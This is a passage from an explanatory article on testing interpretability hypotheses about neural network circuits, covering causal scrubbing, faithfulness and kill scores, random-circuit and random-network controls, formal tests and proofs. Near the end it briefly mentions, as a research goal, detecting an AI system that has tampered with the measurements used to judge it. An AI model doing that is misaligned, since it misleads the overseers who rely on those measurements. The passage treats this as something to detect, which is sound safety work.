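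Sometimes no restriction on the swaps lets the critic expose a wrong hypothesis. For example, no restriction changes the average error of the earlier program that adds a list of numbers and is always off by 2.

The method does better with separately drawn noise. If the critic requires both halves of the noise to come from the same input, the score in that example falls from 100% to 67%. Redwood says this is one reason its algorithm draws many unimportant activations separately by default, since either side can then ask for them to be drawn together.

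The main unsolved problem is that the critic may want to rewrite the network in a form incompatible with the researcher's. For example, the researcher might write part of the network as (*a* + *b*) + *c* and the critic might write it as *a* + (*b* + *c*). The outputs are identical, but neither graph has a node for the other's intermediate total, so padding the graphs isn't enough to pair them. Redwood calls this "a pretty bad problem" because such rewrites are very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

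Even with a general way to join hypotheses, the critic would have a huge number of additions to try. GPT-2 small has 118 heads outside the 26-head indirect-object circuit, and they form about 3 × 10³⁵ sets. A clever search might skip most of these, but Redwood suspects that no efficient method can reject every false explanation. It guesses that the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Redwood therefore treats an explanation as an argument that a later argument may overturn, not as a proof. It also expects that the surviving explanations will by default be impossible for people to understand, although computer programs might still be able to use them.

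### Necessity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure the reverse of faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch the circuit and leave everything else running. They call this *kill*:

kill = (*m*(model) − *m*(model with the circuit patched)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(model with everything patched))

Kill separates two of the hypotheses that tied in the earlier network with two copies of its input. If patching sets a copy to zero, the circuit with only copy A has a kill of 0%, because copy B still supplies the answer. The circuit with both copies has a kill of 100%. Kill is also 67% for the hypothesis in the noise example, which passed the completeness test. But kill doesn't reject the false hypothesis in the example with three components. Removing the first component leaves +2 and −2, which add up to zero, so the hypothesis gets 100% for both faithfulness and kill.

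A high kill can also come from damage to parts that the model needs for everything. To allow for this, the team patches the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtracts the average damage:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill)

If patching a circuit removes 90% of the target behaviour and 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of four others, its net is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Patching the whole network removes every behaviour completely, so its net is 0. The cap and the floor prevent extra damage to the target task, or improvement on another task, from raising a circuit's net.

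The team tested methods for finding circuits on five tasks in each of three language models. *JuntaLearner* is its own method, and *EAP-IG* estimates each component's importance from gradients. The scores below are averages over the 15 combinations, with extra weight on small circuits:

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
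| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The first three methods have almost the same faithfulness, but MAttr scores lower on kill and trails by more on net. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative for three. Its top-ranked heads tended to be the same across tasks, which suggests it was finding generally important heads.

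These results partly reflect what each method optimises. MAttr learns by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner learns by patching the circuit itself, as a kill test does. A good result on a test is weaker evidence when the method trained on it, for the same reason that revising a hypothesis until it passes weakens its score as evidence.

A correct hypothesis can also have a low net, because several tasks may share a mechanism and a circuit that correctly includes the shared heads would score lower. Net is most useful to someone who wants to switch off one behaviour without affecting others.

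### Random circuits and random networks

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison with random circuits of the same size into a statistical test. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it had enough connections to match the size of the circuit being tested. A circuit passed if the test showed that it was more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits.

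They also made the test harder by enlarging the random circuits. The published indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The docstring circuit and an induction circuit beat random circuits with 30% of the connections.

This is less demanding than it sounds. A hypothesis that includes the essential connections will beat most random circuits, even if it also includes irrelevant connections or misdescribes what the components do. For example, if a task depends on 20 particular connections, a random selection of 90% of the model's connections contains all 20 only about 12% of the time. In the network with three components, the first component alone is more faithful than either of the others alone, so the false hypothesis also beats the random alternatives.

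A comparison with random circuits also doesn't penalise a circuit for outperforming the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, and an enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A random set did far worse, so the larger circuit clearly didn't do well by chance, but the comparison doesn't explain why the rest of the model lowers performance.

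Researchers also need to ablate everything the hypothesis leaves out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a circuit. One keeps only the connections the discovery method selected, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second, because it tests a much larger circuit than the one in the hypothesis.

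Another control is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. If it finds an equally good explanation there, the score on the trained network is no evidence of a learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an equivalent experiment in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested so many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

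This control exposes some of the false matches in earlier sections, including the misleading direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP and the non-linear alignment maps. The position paper also suggests randomising a single block or using a partly trained model as controls, and it calls passing such a test a low bar. A hypothesis can easily score above the random-network baseline and still be wrong about the trained network.

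### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
- *Independence*: after the circuit is knocked out, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
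- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from models with known mechanisms and gave the expected results. Of the four from trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

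The equivalence test doesn't reliably separate good circuits from bad ones. The earlier circuit, with a margin of 13 on half of the inputs and −7 on the other half, outperforms a model with a constant margin of 3 on exactly half of the inputs, so it passes despite being wrong on the other half. A circuit whose margin is always 2.999 never outperforms the model, so it fails.

Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no significant difference, and a test with too little data will seldom find one. A circuit that outperforms the model on 75% of inputs should fail equivalence, but it would pass about 76% of the time with ten inputs and about 7% of the time with 100. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does estimate this for its own comparisons between conditions.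 They had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

The knockout results are also hard to interpret. For the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, patching the whole model with activations from an altered prompt did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This can happen in the worked example, where removing the +3 and +2 components leaves a margin of −2, but removing all three components leaves 0. The pattern disappeared when the team set activations to zero instead, and the team concluded that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

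### Models with known mechanisms

To measure how often wrong hypotheses pass a test, we need networks whose mechanisms we know. Shi and colleagues used two such models, both built with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One model reversed a sequence, and the other computed the proportion of tokens in a sequence that were the letter x. Because the researchers knew the programs, they also knew the correct circuits.

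Testing only correct circuits shows that correct hypotheses can pass. To estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, researchers also have to test wrong hypotheses and count how many pass. The earlier experiment with a program that adds four digits did this on a small scale, and one of the 23 alternative orders passed (about 4%). That order is barely wrong, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*.

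The 4% figure doesn't apply to causal scrubbing in general. Every wrong hypothesis in that experiment specified its intermediate totals, and the program made no errors that could hide a mistake. With the program that is always off by 2, the one wrong hypothesis tested got a perfect score. A useful estimate would require testing the kind of wrong hypotheses researchers propose, which tend to be nearly right, on networks with backups, noise and opposing components. Compiled programs may be too tidy for this. The small two-rule transformers in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are a compromise, because they are trained but their mechanisms are partly known.

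### Proofs of performance

A proof must account for the components that a hypothesis omits. Suppose we want to prove that the network with three components always gets the right answer, and we know that the first contributes +3 and that each of the others contributes something between −2 and +2. From these bounds, the margin could be as low as 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails. If we also know that the others always contribute exactly +2 and −2, the margin is always 3 and the proof succeeds. The hypothesis that names only the first component isn't enough for a proof, even though it scores 100% on faithfulness.

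Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found the same thing in networks trained on group multiplication, where the two less complete explanations led to no useful guarantee.

A proof is evidence for an explanation only if it depends on that explanation. There are 14,400 pairs of rearrangements of five objects, so a computer could establish a network's exact accuracy by trying every pair, without anyone understanding the network. A proof that needs much less computation must rely on structure in the weights, so it is more informative about the mechanism. A weak bound is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the proof may only have used too many pessimistic approximations. Hadad and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers also show that the computation required quickly becomes a problem.

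### What an explanation lets people do

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research work, made the comment quoted earlier about not knowing what the recovered-loss numbers meant. He called his earlier confidence in them a substantial mistake. He thought the explanations might be good enough for work on AI alignment, or so incomplete that they were basically useless, and he couldn't tell which from the scores.

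He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or telling which of several mechanisms the model is using. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing to search for explanations, but they would judge the results by success at the task. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they write good text.

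This would catch some errors that the other tests miss. Someone who thought the network in the earlier example recognised cows rather than the grass behind them would soon find the mistake by trying to predict its answers for cows on a beach.

The proposal also has weaknesses, since a wrong explanation can be good enough for a particular task and a right one may not help if the task is too hard. Researchers can also use trial and error to find inputs that make a model fail, so they would need to check that people with the explanation do better than people without it. Success would then show that the explanation is useful for that task, but not that it is right about every component.

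In a later review of the work, Shlegeris wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. He thought such explanations were infeasible and wished the team had never tried to produce them. He advised researchers who study model internals to measure performance on practical problems instead, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing had been fairly successful on small models, and that an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up well when tested with it. The two positions are compatible because Shlegeris's claim excluded toy models.

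The table compares the main ways in which a wrong hypothesis can score high with the tests that can expose it and those that can miss it:

| Reason for the high score | Tests that can expose it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Two omitted components cancel exactly | Ablating either one alone; adding only one to the hypothesis; a proof | Completeness; kill; random circuits |
| An omitted backup takes over after an ablation | Completeness; kill | Ablating the backup alone; random circuits |
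| Separate draws shrink shared noise and hide an omission | An addition that draws the noise together; kill | Completeness |
| Gains on some inputs balance losses on others | Comparing outputs input by input | Equivalence; adversarial additions |
| The outputs are right but the steps are wrong | Naming the intermediate results and swapping them | Any test that only compares outputs |
| The hypothesis names a closely correlated feature | Predictions for new data that separate the features | Tests that use only the original data |
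| A patch opens a route that the model doesn't use | Patching the whole activation; repeating the search with random weights | Testing the same patch on new examples |
| Two copies can each produce the output | Completeness; kill | Faithfulness with zero ablation; ablating one copy alone |
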